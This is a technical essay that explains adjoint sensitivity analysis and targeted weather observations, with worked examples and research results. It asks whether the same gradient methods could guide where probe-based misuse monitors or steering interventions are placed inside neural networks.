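# Adjoint sensitivity and targeted weather observation as a guide to placing monitors in neural networks

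## Background: forecast error, model gradients and AI monitors

Adjoint sensitivity analysis calculates how much one chosen result of a computer model would change if the model's starting values were slightly different. Meteorologists adopted it quickly from the late 1980s, and one of its uses was deciding where to take extra weather measurements. A weather centre picks an important forecast, such as the strength of a storm two days from now. It then runs the derivative of its forecast model backwards from that storm to the present, which produces a map of where errors in the estimate of the current atmosphere would most reduce the forecast's accuracy. An aircraft can then take measurements there. Meteorologists call these targeted observations, or adaptive observations. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *adaptive observations* defines them as measurements intended to improve the starting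 state for one selected forecast.

Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn by backpropagation, which computes the same kind of derivative in the same backward order. AI companies have begun to run small detectors on the internal workings of these networks to catch misuse. The weather method is a candidate for choosing where in the network such a detector should read.

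### How a forecast is made, and how it goes wrong

A forecast begins with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The measurements contain errors and leave large gaps. Satellites also detect radiation, from which the centre has to infer temperature and humidity.

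The centre already has a good guess at the current state of the atmosphere, from a short forecast that it started some hours earlier. Data assimilation combines that forecast with the new observations, weighing the uncertainty in each. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* calls the result the analysis, the best available estimate of the present state. The forecast model then steps the analysis forward in time, and the first hours of that run supply the guess for the next round.

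ECMWF has done this since November 1997 with a method called 4D-Var, which looks for the starting state that best fits both the earlier forecast and all the observations in a twelve-hour window. It finds that state by running the model forward and its adjoint backward several times. According to ECMWF's *20 years of 4D-Var*, the corrections are typically a degree of temperature at most, or a small shift in the position of a weather system.

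Small corrections are worth making because small errors grow. ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts* gives an example that starts with a number between −2 and 2, then repeatedly squares it and subtracts 2. The sequences starting from 0.4 and 0.4001 stay close for about ten steps, then bear no relation to each other.

The derivative of the rule is twice the current number, so each step multiplies a small error by that amount. From 0.4 the sequence goes to −1.84, then 1.3856, then −0.0801. The multipliers are 0.8, −3.68 and 2.7712, and their product is about −8.2. An error of 0.0001 at the start should therefore be about −0.0008 after three steps, and running both sequences confirms this. A tangent linear model of the atmosphere multiplies errors in the same way, but with tables of derivatives instead of single numbers. Like this product, it becomes inaccurate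 once the error is large.

Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors in an early global model of the atmosphere doubled in about five days. The two-week limit on weather forecasting comes from extrapolating that figure, as Vonich and Hakim (2025) recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Errors in smaller structures can double much faster. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) cites an estimate by Lorenz, who founded the study of chaos in weather, of a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm. Error growth also depends on the error's location and that day's weather. Targeting is conceivable because an error in one region can fade while an equal one elsewhere spoils the forecast.

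### One number and its gradient

Which errors matter depends on the forecast metric, J, a single number computed from the forecast. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) gives as examples the mean-squared error of surface temperature over an area, the central pressure of a cyclone, and the total rain over a region. J must vary smoothly with the forecast, so it cannot be the position of a pressure minimum that a program finds by comparing grid points.

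One can find out what J depends on by changing the starting conditions, running the forecast again and seeing how much J changes. Meteorologists mostly worked this way before adjoints, but Errico objects that the test measures the effect of only one particular change, and that another of the same size in the same general area may have a quite different effect. A thorough test would change each starting value separately. ECMWF counts 452 billion values at any one moment across the 51 parallel forecasts of its ensemble, or nearly nine billion per forecast, so testing each one would take nearly nine billion runs, which is impractical.

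One backward run of the adjoint produces all nine billion answers. Together they form the gradient of J, which gives the change in J per unit change in each starting value. The effect of any small disturbance can be estimated by multiplying each part of it by the matching entry in the gradient and adding up the products. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry on *adjoint sensitivity* defines the term as this gradient and describes the sum as a first-order approximation to the true change.

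Errico's adjoint took about as much computing as one ordinary run of the forecast model, which is typical of the method in any field. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule: the gradient of a single output takes a small constant multiple of the computing needed for the original calculation, usually two to three and always less than six, however many inputs there are. For a test function with 50 inputs, finding the gradient took almost 29 times as long as evaluating the function when the inputs were changed one at a time, and about twice as long with the backward method. The backward run needs more memory, since the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate values of the forward run, and each metric J needs its own backward run.

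Errico's example is a cyclone that deepened rapidly on 14 February 1982. He defined J as the average spin of the air in the lower half of the atmosphere, inside a box around the storm, at the end of a 24-hour forecast. One adjoint run gave the sensitivity of J to wind, temperature and humidity at every grid point a day earlier. J was most sensitive to changes in the lower-middle atmosphere, at a pressure of about 65 kilopascals. Simpler reasoning about cyclones might have suggested the surface or the top of the weather layer instead. At the most sensitive point for each variable, a one-degree change in temperature affected J nine times as much as a one-metre-per-second change in wind.

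He then checked the gradient against the full model. Within a square 2,000 kilometres on a side, he raised the moisture where the gradient was positive and lowered it by the same amount where it was negative. J rose by about an eighth, and the adjoint had overestimated the rise by 17%. When he raised the moisture by that amount at all the same points, the effect was only one-seventh as large, because the effects in the positive and negative areas largely cancelled. A forecaster who had tried only the uniform change would have wrongly concluded that moisture in that square hardly mattered.

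A large gradient does not by itself mark the place to measure, since the analysis may already be accurate there.

### The same calculation in a neural network

A language model, too, applies a long chain of steps to a collection of numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's list on its own. The layer adds both results to what was there before, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for each possible next token.

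The numbers at any internal point of the network are called activations, and a site is a particular layer, component and token position. The main experiments in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 100 million activations in the residual stream alone. Changing them one by one and rerunning the model each time is as infeasible as it is in weather forecasting.

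In training, a program compares the model's output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number. Backpropagation then computes how that error would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that define its layers. Along the way, it also computes how the error would respond to a small change in each activation, which is a by-product in training but is the result that matters for choosing where to place monitors.

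A short derivation shows that the two fields are doing one calculation. Suppose a model takes three steps, from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ to x₃, and J depends on x₃. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the tables of derivatives (the Jacobian matrices) of the three steps, with values from the ordinary forward run, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to x₃. By the chain rule, a small change δx₀ at the start changes J by

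δJ ≈ gᵀ M₃ M₂ M₁ δx₀

Working from the right, one carries the change δx₀ forward through each step in turn. This is the tangent linear model, and every new δx₀ needs a new run. Working from the left, one never touches δx₀ until the end, so a single pass serves for all possible changes:

λ₃ = g,  λ₂ = M₃ᵀ λ₃,  λ₁ = M₂ᵀ λ₂,  λ₀ = M₁ᵀ λ₁

The superscript ᵀ means the transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Meteorologists use the term "adjoint" because of these transposes. The last line gives λ₀, the gradient of J with respect to the starting state. The λ on each line above it is the gradient with respect to the state at that stage, so the pass also gives the sensitivities at all intermediate points.

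These lines describe an adjoint model if the x's are successive states of the atmosphere, and backpropagation if they are the activations after successive layers. Training only adds the step of multiplying each λ by the derivative of its layer with respect to the weights. *The Information Limits of Neural Controlled Differential Equations Under Sparse Observations* (2026) writes out the same recursion for a neural model of irregularly sampled data. Alan Geer, in a 2020 memorandum for ECMWF, called the adjoint method and backpropagation "mathematically identical". Baydin and colleagues list "adjoint mode" as another name for the general technique and trace it to control theory around 1960, well before machine learning researchers reinvented it more than once.

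Weather centres have traditionally derived adjoint code from the forecast model line by line, which Errico found straightforward but tedious. Neural network software computes the same kind of derivative automatically, in the backward pass. Data assimilation research has started to use this automation too. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) performs data assimilation on small test systems without a hand-written adjoint. Higgs (2026), writing for a data assimilation group at the University of Reading, observes that the "saliency maps" AI researchers use to show what a network's output depends on amount to adjoint sensitivity calculations under another name.

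### Reading a site and changing it

People do two different things with a site, and the word "monitoring" can blur them.

One way to use a model's activations is to read them with a probe, a small classifier that estimates some property from them, for instance whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A monitor built on a probe raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Probes are attractive because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so they add very little computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes as having moved from analysis to deployment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that informed the probes now used to detect misuse in Google's Gemini models. The probes in that paper read from one fixed layer, somewhere in the middle of the network, and a gradient might improve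 this kind of choice.

Researchers can also change a model's activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activations at a site with those from a second input, and runs the rest of the network. If the output shifts towards the second input's output, the site matters for the behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that an operator adds to the activations while the model is in use, to push its behaviour one way. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) patches each layer in turn to find the one with the most effect, then builds its steering vectors there. This search is an example of the forward method, since it reruns the model for each candidate layer. Attribution patching replaces the reruns with an estimate from a gradient.

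In weather forecasting, there is little practical difference between measuring the atmosphere at a sensitive spot and changing the forecast, because data assimilation uses the measurement to correct the starting state. A neural network's activations are already known exactly, so reading them doesn't correct anything.

The question is therefore whether the gradient shows where to read and whether it shows where to intervene. The second part looks easier to answer, since a gradient is by definition the response of J to a small change. The gradient is less directly related to reading. A site may hold a clear record of some property that the rest of the network never uses, in which case a probe would do well there even though the gradient would be near zero. Conversely, the output may depend heavily on a site whose activations look much the same for harmful and harmless requests.

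Repeated searches of the preprint literature up to November 2026 found no experiment that computes an adjoint-style sensitivity inside a network, uses it to place a monitor or an intervention, and compares the result with other placements. Some recent work comes close. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) checks the gradients of neural forecast models against a true adjoint. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) takes a diagnostic that weather centres use to measure how much a forecast depends on each observation and applies it to a neural weather model. *Confidence Without Cause* trains a probe on a language model's activations and edits them, with random edits of equal size as a control, but does not use a placement rule from meteorology.

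The remaining evidence is indirect. Forecasters have flown to the locations the calculation identified and compared forecasts with and without the extra data. These comparisons can show what targeting achieves at full scale, though only for weather. Neural weather models are an intermediate case because they involve the same physical questions but use a network's derivatives. For language models, patching and steering experiments give evidence about where to intervene, and comparisons of probes at different layers give evidence about where to read activations.

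## Theory: what makes an observation valuable

The value of an extra observation depends on how large the analysis error is likely to be at that place, how strongly J responds to that error, how accurate the instrument is, and how data assimilation spreads the correction to neighbouring places. The adjoint supplies only the sensitivity of J. *Statistical design for adaptive weather observations* (Berliner et al., 1999) treats targeting as a problem of statistical design and shows where each of these factors enters the calculation. The full calculation is too large for a real forecast model. *Adaptive observations, the Hessian metric and singular vectors* (Leutbecher, 2003) describes the methods in use as attempts to approximate it.

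### The value of a single observation

Let the vector e be the error in the starting state, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to that state. To first order, the error in J is gᵀe. Nobody knows e, but a weather centre can estimate how large such errors usually are and how they vary together. The covariance matrix B holds these estimates for the errors that remain after the routine observations have been used. The variance of the error in J is then gᵀBg.

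Now add one instrument with error variance r. It measures hᵀx, some combination of the values in the state x. If it measures a single value at one site, h is 1 for that value and 0 for all others. The forecaster compares the reading with the value expected from the analysis. The difference, d, consists of hᵀe plus the instrument's own error, so its variance is hᵀBh + r. Its covariance with the error in J is gᵀBh. As in ordinary regression, the best linear estimate of the error in J is d times the covariance divided by the variance. Correcting J by that estimate lowers its error variance by

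(gᵀBh)² / (hᵀBh + r)

Bergot and Doerenbecher (2002), in *A study on the optimization of the deployment of targeted observations*, derive the general version for any number of observations and call it Kalman Filter Sensitivity. The formula does not use the measured value, so a forecast centre can calculate how useful an observation would be before anyone makes it. The derivation assumes that the forecast model is perfect, errors grow linearly and B is correct.

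Suppose J depends on a coastal site and an ocean site whose errors are uncorrelated. The sensitivity is 3 at the coast and 1 in the ocean. The coast is well observed, so its error variance is only 0.1, while the ocean's is 4. The error variance of J is then 3² × 0.1 + 1² × 4 = 4.9. An instrument with error variance r = 1 would reduce this by (3 × 0.1)² / 1.1, or about 0.08, at the coast. In the ocean it would reduce it by 4² / 5 = 3.2, about 39 times as much, even though J is less sensitive there.

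The first ocean reading cuts the error variance there from 4 to 0.8, so a second removes only about 0.36 and a third 0.14. A fourth would remove 0.07, so after the third the aircraft should go to the coast instead.

Correlated errors can change the ranking further. If the errors at the two sites had a covariance of −0.3, a first reading at the coast would be worth nothing, because any correction there would imply an opposite correction in the ocean and the two effects on J would cancel. A site where the gradient is zero can also be well worth reading. For example, J might not depend on a third site at all, but the error there could have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3.2 with the error at the original ocean site. A reading there would reveal much of the ocean site's error and so remove 3.2² / 5, or about 2.05, which is 25 times what a reading at the most sensitive site removes.

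Bergot and Doerenbecher found a similar effect along a line of 100 points, where the gradient peaked in the middle and changed sign on either side. The best site depended on the ratio of the distance over which errors were correlated to the width of the sensitive area. At a ratio of 0.1, the best site was the peak of the gradient. At 0.4, a reading at the peak achieved only about a third of the reduction available elsewhere. Data assimilation spreads a correction at the peak to neighbours where the gradient has the opposite sign, and the effects partly cancel, as they did when Errico raised the moisture uniformly. At a ratio of 2, all sites in the sensitive area were about equally good.

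Finding the best set of observations is harder, because the value of each depends on the others. A common shortcut is to pick the best single site, update B as if that site had already been observed, and then pick the next. The resulting set may not be the best possible, but this method accounts for redundancy.

### Singular vectors and the choice of norm

The simplest targeting method is to send the aircraft where the gradient is largest. This would be right if errors were equally large everywhere and uncorrelated. Singular vectors instead identify which starting errors, of a given size, will grow most by the end of the forecast. Finding them doesn't require choosing a single J in advance, but it does require choosing a norm, the rule for measuring the size of an error, because an error may combine degrees of temperature with metres per second of wind, which can't be added directly.

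Let M be the tangent linear model for the whole forecast. Measure an error v at the start by vᵀNv, and the error Mv that it grows into by (Mv)ᵀE(Mv). The matrix E can be set to count only errors inside the region of interest. The errors that maximise the ratio of final to initial size solve the eigenvalue problem

MᵀEMv = λNv

The leading singular vector is the v with the largest λ, and the others follow in decreasing order of λ. Each λ is the growth in squared size, and its square root is the singular value. A centre finds the leading vectors by running the tangent linear model forward and the adjoint backward many times, without writing out M. *Targeting observations using singular vectors* (Buizza and Montani, 1999) computes a target area by averaging the leading vectors' energy at each place, with more weight on the vectors that grow most.

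The leading singular vector depends on the norm N. In the example of the coastal and ocean sites with uncorrelated errors, let the final size be the square of the change in J. If N weights errors at both sites equally, the leading singular vector is proportional to g, with three parts coast to one part ocean. If N is the inverse of B, the vector is proportional to Bg, with 0.3 parts coast to 4 parts ocean, and its λ is 4.9, the entire error variance of J. The inverse of B is the more sensible norm because it gives unlikely errors a large size, so the search favours errors that the analysis could plausibly contain. Hansen and Smith (2000) argue in *The Role of Operational Constraints in Selecting Supplementary Observations* that a huge initial uncertainty that grows a little can do more damage than a tiny one that grows a lot.

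Weather centres nevertheless began with a norm based on the total energy of the perturbation, which is much easier to compute. *Predicting forecast uncertainty with singular vectors and ensemble-derived analysis error covariances* (Buehner, 2004) reports that ECMWF and the US Naval Research Laboratory were still using it in 2004. *Singular vectors, metrics, and adaptive observations* (Palmer et al., 1998) had defended energy as a first approximation to the right norm. *Forecast skill of targeted observations* (Cardinali and Buizza, 2003) lists as a weakness that the energy norm ignores the characteristics of the data assimilation system. Cardinali and Buizza's diagnostic, which Leutbecher cites as evidence of the mismatch, showed that much of the forecast error lay along the energy-based singular vectors, but the extra observations mostly changed the analysis in other directions.

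Hessian singular vectors use the better norm, which comes from the cost function that methods such as 4D-Var minimise to find the best-fitting starting state. The function's matrix of second derivatives, its Hessian, estimates the inverse of the analysis error covariance. The function curves steeply in directions where the data constrain the state tightly, so an error in such a direction counts as large. The method therefore searches for growing errors that existing observations have not ruled out, but it requires solving a harder eigenvalue problem.

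It is less clear how much this matters in practice. One test used Lothar, the storm that struck France on 26 December 1999. Thorpe's *Predictability and Targeted Observations* describes how Leutbecher and colleagues treated one 48-hour forecast as the truth and added 40 simulated soundings from it to a poor forecast. They tried 14 different target areas. The area chosen with Hessian singular vectors did almost as well as the best of them. But it overlapped considerably with the area chosen with the energy norm, which takes less computation, so for this storm aircraft would have gone to much the same region with either method.

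### Sensitivity to the observations themselves

Even a good singular vector identifies only a region, not how many observations the region needs or how far apart they should be. Baker and Daley (2000), in *Observation and background adjoint sensitivity in the adaptive observation-targeting problem*, pointed out that the targeting methods used in earlier field campaigns had all ignored the data assimilation system that would receive the measurements. Planners could therefore waste an aircraft's instruments on measurements that conflicted with others or added little to them.

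They carried the adjoint one step further back, through the data assimilation itself. The result is the gradient of J with respect to each observation. For a single extra observation it is

gᵀBh / (hᵀBh + r)

Observation sensitivity is how far J moves for each unit by which the reading differs from what the analysis predicted. In the example it is 0.27 at the coast and 0.8 in the ocean, which correctly ranks the ocean site first. In *Observation adjoint sensitivity and the adaptive observation-targeting problem*, Baker found it largest for isolated, accurate observations near strong gradients with a spatial scale similar to that of the errors in the earlier forecast. It was much weaker where the gradient varied over short distances. Targets chosen this way could therefore differ considerably from those chosen from g alone. Forecasting centres later used the same adjoint to estimate the impact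 of past observations.

An observation's value is the fall in variance it produces. This equals the square of Baker and Daley's sensitivity multiplied by hᵀBh + r, the expected squared difference between the reading and the prediction. The sensitivity and the fall in variance can rank sites differently where accuracy changes abruptly. Bergot and Doerenbecher simulated a coastline with an observation at every fifth point on land and none over the ocean. With the correlation ratio at 0.4, the sensitivity to an extra observation roughly doubled near the coast and was highest there, but the fall in variance was largest at a site out over the ocean. A coastal reading that differed from the prediction would have changed J strongly, but the nearby land stations made a large difference less likely.

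### Ensembles instead of adjoints

The quantities in the formula can also be estimated without an adjoint. A centre that runs an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting states can calculate J for each member, along with the reading the proposed instrument would have given in that member's starting state. As before, the fall in variance is the squared covariance of J with the reading, divided by the sum of r and the reading's variance, but the covariance and the reading's variance are now estimated from the ensemble.

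Ensemble sensitivity is the slope of the line fitted to J against one starting value across the ensemble members. *Comparing Adjoint- and Ensemble-Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Observation Targeting* (Ancell and Hakim, 2007) shows that this slope equals the site's entry of Bg divided by the error variance there, which relates it to the adjoint. The adjoint gives the effect on J of changing one value while all the others stay fixed, which is the relevant quantity for deciding where to intervene. The ensemble slope gives the change in J to expect on learning that the value is different, including the effect of everything that tends to differ along with it, so it is closer to what is needed for deciding where to read.

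When errors at different sites are uncorrelated, the adjoint and ensemble sensitivities are identical. In the example, both are 3 at the coast and 1 in the ocean, so choosing by ensemble sensitivity alone would also put the instrument at the coast, which is the wrong site. The choice still has to account for the error variance and the accuracy of the instrument. If the errors at the two sites have a covariance of −0.3, the adjoint sensitivity at the coast stays at 3 while the ensemble sensitivity there drops to zero.

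Ancell and Hakim compared adjoint and ensemble sensitivity for a 24-hour forecast of air pressure at a point in western Washington State, using 90 ensemble members. The adjoint fields had small, strongly tilted structures in the lower atmosphere, while the ensemble fields had much broader features associated with recognisable weather systems. The best places for an extra observation were away from the peaks of both fields.

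*Adaptive sampling with the ensemble transform Kalman filter Part I* (Bishop, Etherton and Majumdar, 2001) introduced the ensemble transform Kalman filter, which applies the idea to whole sets of observations. For each set, the filter computes a small matrix with one row and one column per ensemble member. The matrix recombines the members so that their spread matches the error that would remain after assimilating those observations. If errors grow linearly, the same recombination applies to forecasts that the centre has already run, so a planner can compare many possible flights quickly without new runs. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction used the method to choose among flight tracks drawn in advance.

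The filter is fast, but its estimates contain sampling error. In an ensemble of 51, two unrelated quantities will typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance, and a search over many sites will find larger ones. The filter's data assimilation also differed from the system the US centre used for its forecasts. Leutbecher compared the filter's predictions with those from Hessian singular vectors for flights on 4 February 2003, which were meant to improve a forecast over Alaska. The singular vectors favoured flights from Hawaii over flights from Alaska, while the filter showed little difference between the two bases. However, the two methods ranked the tracks from each base in a fairly similar order.

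### Tests in a model with forty variables

Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, tested targeting rules in a model small enough to run for years of simulated weather. It has 40 sites in a ring, each with one value that obeys

dXⱼ/dt = (Xⱼ₊₁ − Xⱼ₋₂)Xⱼ₋₁ − Xⱼ + F

With F = 8 the values vary chaotically and small errors double in about two days. Twenty neighbouring sites represented ocean and twenty represented land. Every six hours the program observed all land sites, with a typical error of 0.2, and one ocean site chosen by the rule under test. Each observation replaced the forecast value at its site. The forecast model used a slightly smaller F than the simulated truth, to imitate model error.

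Plain adjoint sensitivity did badly when Lorenz and Emanuel used it to target the ocean site to which the westernmost land site was most sensitive. With sensitivities calculated seven days ahead, the results were almost the same as for choosing sites at random. With three-day sensitivities, the one-day forecast at that land site improved greatly, but the three-day forecast, which the rule was meant to help, did not improve at all. Lorenz and Emanuel suggested that beyond about five days the corrections were too large for the linear approximation, and that at shorter ranges the rule kept returning to the same few sites, where earlier readings had already removed most of the error.

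The rules that worked targeted errors in the current analysis. "Multiple breeding" kept 15 slightly disturbed copies of the forecasting cycle, kept the disturbances small, and targeted the site where they were largest. "Multiple replication" gave each copy observations with fresh random errors and let the copies drift apart. The singular vectors in the table below were the disturbances that would have grown most by the present if introduced ten days earlier. The more usual singular vectors, computed for growth over the coming days, were unproductive.

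| Rule for choosing the ocean site | Error at 1 day | 3 days | 6 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 2.03 | 3.38 | 4.48 |
| Multiple breeding | 0.71 | 1.62 | 2.97 | 4.20 |
| Backward-looking singular vectors | 0.64 | 1.53 | 2.90 | 4.16 |
| Multiple replication | 0.48 | 1.29 | 2.71 | 4.05 |

These errors, from Lorenz and Emanuel's results, are typical (root-mean-square) values over all land sites, averaged over five five-year periods. A worthless forecast would have an error of about 5.1. In another experiment, they removed all the routine observations. Four observations every six hours, placed by multiple replication, kept the typical analysis error down to 0.27. Random placement needed nine to do about as well.

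Lorenz and Emanuel were cautious about applying this result to the real atmosphere. Their model has no rapidly deepening storms, and values at neighbouring sites are almost unrelated, so a reading at one site is little help in estimating the value at the next. They suspected that the ranking of the rules would stay the same with better data assimilation, but allowed that a more realistic network of observations might make an adjoint method competitive.

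Hansen and Smith found that the ranking did change. They kept the model but replaced the crude data assimilation with an ensemble Kalman filter of 1,024 members, which weighs forecasts and observations by their uncertainty. They also used the inverse error covariance as the norm for forward-looking singular vectors. With these changes, singular vectors beat random choice and came close to multiple breeding, but targeting the largest estimated uncertainty still worked best. When Hansen and Smith cut the observation errors to a quarter of their original size, singular vectors did as well as targeting the largest uncertainty, and at a sixteenth they did better. Singular vectors rely on a linear approximation that is accurate only for small errors. In the original setup, it had been wrong by well over 100% over the ten-day interval. The conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) avoids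 this approximation by using the full model.

Hansen and Smith also measured how much targeting could gain by accounting for error growth. They compared two ideal rules that use the simulated truth, which no real forecaster has. Targeting the site with the largest analysis error left an average analysis error of 1.14. Choosing the site that would most improve the three-day forecast left a larger average error, 1.67, but gave better forecasts beyond a day and a half. Information about how errors will grow is therefore useful, but a method needs fairly accurate estimates of the present errors to use it.

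Leutbecher tested the variance calculation in the same small model. On each of 1,000 days, he tried an extra observation at each of the 20 ocean sites and compared the actual improvement in a two-day forecast with the predicted one. With a full Kalman filter, which updates B from day to day, the predictions were only slightly too high on average. With a fixed B, closer to what weather centres used, the predictions still ranked the observations well but greatly overstated the benefit. In both cases, moving the observation each day improved forecasts more than leaving it at the best fixed site. Most of the advantage came from avoiding the worst 5–10% of forecasts.

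## Computer tests of the linear approximation in weather models

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change to the starting state of a forecast. Actual errors in the starting state are finite, and the important ones grow during the forecast, so an aircraft guided by a correctly computed gradient can still be sent to the wrong place. Meteorologists have tested the linear approximation by slightly changing the starting state, running the full model, and comparing the result with that of a linear model. Their estimates of how long the approximation holds mostly range from less than a day to about three days.

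### The twin test

In an exactly linear model, warming one place by half a degree and cooling it by half a degree would have equal and opposite effects on the forecast. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, used this symmetry to measure nonlinearity. Their test takes three runs of the full model: one from the analysis, one with a perturbation added to the analysis, and one with the same perturbation subtracted. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the differences between the two perturbed forecasts and the unperturbed one at some later time. The relative nonlinearity is

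Θ = ‖δ⁺ + δ⁻‖ / ½(‖δ⁺‖ + ‖δ⁻‖)

where the double bars stand for size in a chosen norm. Θ is 0 if the twins are still equal and opposite, and 2 if they have become identical. The test uses only forward runs, so it works for any model, including a neural network.

We can calculate Θ for the earlier chaos example, in which each step squares the number and subtracts 2. Starting from 0.4, the next number is −1.84. Starting from 0.5 gives −1.75 and starting from 0.3 gives −1.91, so the twin perturbations of +0.1 and −0.1 become +0.09 and −0.07. Their sum, 0.02, divided by their average size, 0.08, gives a Θ of 0.25.

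Both weather centres in the study already ran ensembles whose members came in such pairs, so the test needed hardly any new forecasts. The European data covered 87 days between December 1996 and August 1998, with 25 pairs a day. ECMWF built its perturbations from singular vectors computed for growth over 48 hours and scaled them to roughly the size of analysis errors. The American data covered 25 days in the autumn of 1997, with five pairs a day from a breeding method related to the one Lorenz and Emanuel tried. Gilmour and colleagues measured the pairs by the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which lies in the middle of the weather layer, over the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics.

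After 48 hours, Θ for the European pairs averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.42 to 1.08. The American pairs already averaged 0.47 after 24 hours. Gilmour and colleagues concluded that the linear regime often lasted less than a day and never reached two days. If anything, their choice of norm, the height field, favoured the linear approximation, because it gave the most linear results of the norms they tried. Total energy, the usual norm for targeting with singular vectors, gave the least linear results.

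The twins differed mostly in pattern, and at 48 hours the difference in their sizes was less than 5% of the sum of their sizes. A map for one forecast from December 1996 showed strong nonlinearity in separate patches, some of which coincided with low-pressure systems. Targeted observations are often meant to improve forecasts of such systems.

Gilmour and colleagues describe Θ as the error from assuming linear growth, which at 48 hours was typically 70% of the size of the evolved perturbation. Strictly, Θ measures the error from predicting one twin as the mirror image of the other. A tangent linear forecast can have a smaller error. In the number example, it gives +0.08 and −0.08, each wrong by 0.01, or 12.5% of the twins' average size. Both errors have the same sign, so they add up in Θ. In general, the tangent linear error averaged over the two twins is at least half of Θ, so a Θ of 0.70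 means an average error of at least 35%.

A low Θ does not prove that a model is behaving linearly. If the forecast changed by the cube of the starting perturbation, the twins would stay exactly equal and opposite, so Θ would be zero. But the derivative at the starting point would also be zero, so the linear approximation would predict no change. The test also runs both twins in the full model, so it cannot detect mistakes or omissions in the tangent linear model that a centre uses. For both reasons, Θ gives only an upper limit on how long the linear approximation is useful.

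### One day or three

The American Meteorological Society's *Tangent linear approximation* entry gives two to three days as the time the approximation holds for large weather systems outside the tropics, when the linear model is dry. Errico gave up to three days for dry physics and reported good results for about one day where condensation and rain matter.

These figures differ from Gilmour's partly because the researchers required different levels of accuracy. In 1995 Buizza measured the correlation between one twin and the mirror image of the other, and counted their growth as approximately linear until the correlation fell to 0.7, which took two to two and a half days. For twins of the same size with correlation c, Θ = √(2 − 2c), so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a Θ of about 0.77. The European twins in the later study had a correlation of 0.75 at 48 hours and would still have passed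 Buizza's test, but Gilmour and colleagues considered an error of that size far too large.

The size of the perturbation also matters. Gilmour and colleagues showed this with a statistical model of a laboratory experiment in which a heated, rotating ring of fluid imitates the large-scale circulation of the atmosphere. They counted the linear approximation as acceptable when Θ was below 0.2. After five time steps, it was acceptable for more than 80% of starting states when the perturbations were small, but for fewer than 10% when they were ten times larger.

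Several of the earlier studies had also used simplified models or random perturbations. Singular vectors are chosen to grow faster than random perturbations, so they become too large for the linear approximation sooner. In one ECMWF case, the leading vector grew about twelvefold in 48 hours. Targeting is meant to find such fast-growing errors, so the shorter estimates of how long the approximation holds are probably the relevant ones.

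The forecast metric J can nevertheless be more nearly linear than the full weather pattern. In Errico's moisture test, for example, the adjoint overestimated the change in J by 17%. When he reversed the signs of the perturbation, the estimate was within 2% of the full model's result. J rose by 1.04 units in the first test and fell by about 1.21 in the second, which gives a Θ of roughly 0.15 for J. The tests covered one storm over 24 hours, with J averaged over a large box. They suggest that a gradient can be useful for a broad average even when the details of the forecast are no longer linear.

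The linear approximation fails sooner in finer models. Stappers and Barkmeijer (2012), in *Optimal linearization trajectories for tangent linear models*, cite an estimate that it holds for about an hour and a half in models detailed enough to represent individual clouds. They also found a partial remedy. Much of the nonlinearity in the equations of air flow comes from products of two variables, for instance when the wind carries temperature along. For such products, the linear calculation becomes exact if one takes the derivatives halfway between the unperturbed and perturbed forecasts. In the number example, the derivative halfway between 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.1 gives the correct change of 0.09.

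The halfway path is unknown at the start, but repeated tangent linear runs can approach it, each using the result of the last. Stappers and Barkmeijer tried this in a simplified atmospheric model with a perturbation much larger than a typical analysis error. After two days, an ordinary tangent linear forecast had a correlation of 0.55 with the true change. Four rounds of the iterative method raised this to 0.99. The method is harder to use for targeting because the halfway path depends on the perturbation. A single backward run no longer holds for all possible errors, and nobody knows before the flight which error the analysis contains.

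### Thresholds, chaos and missing physics

Some processes in a weather model switch on at a threshold. Errico's example is a scheme that produces rain only when relative humidity exceeds 100%. If the humidity at some point is 98%, a tiny increase produces no rain, so the derivative of rainfall with respect to moisture is zero. An increase of five percentage points would produce rain, but the linear model would still predict none, because the derivative is correct only up to the threshold. Modellers can replace the switch with a smooth curve. Errico notes that this may even be more realistic, since the scheme represents many different conditions within one grid box.

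Chaos causes a different failure, which smoothing the model's formulas would not fix. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, studied it in Lorenz's 1963 model, which uses three equations to describe a layer of fluid heated from below. The parameter r represents the temperature difference across the layer, and the variable z represents the heat flow. Over long runs, the average of z increases almost linearly with r, with a slope of about 0.96. Lea and colleagues used the adjoint to estimate this slope from runs of four lengths.

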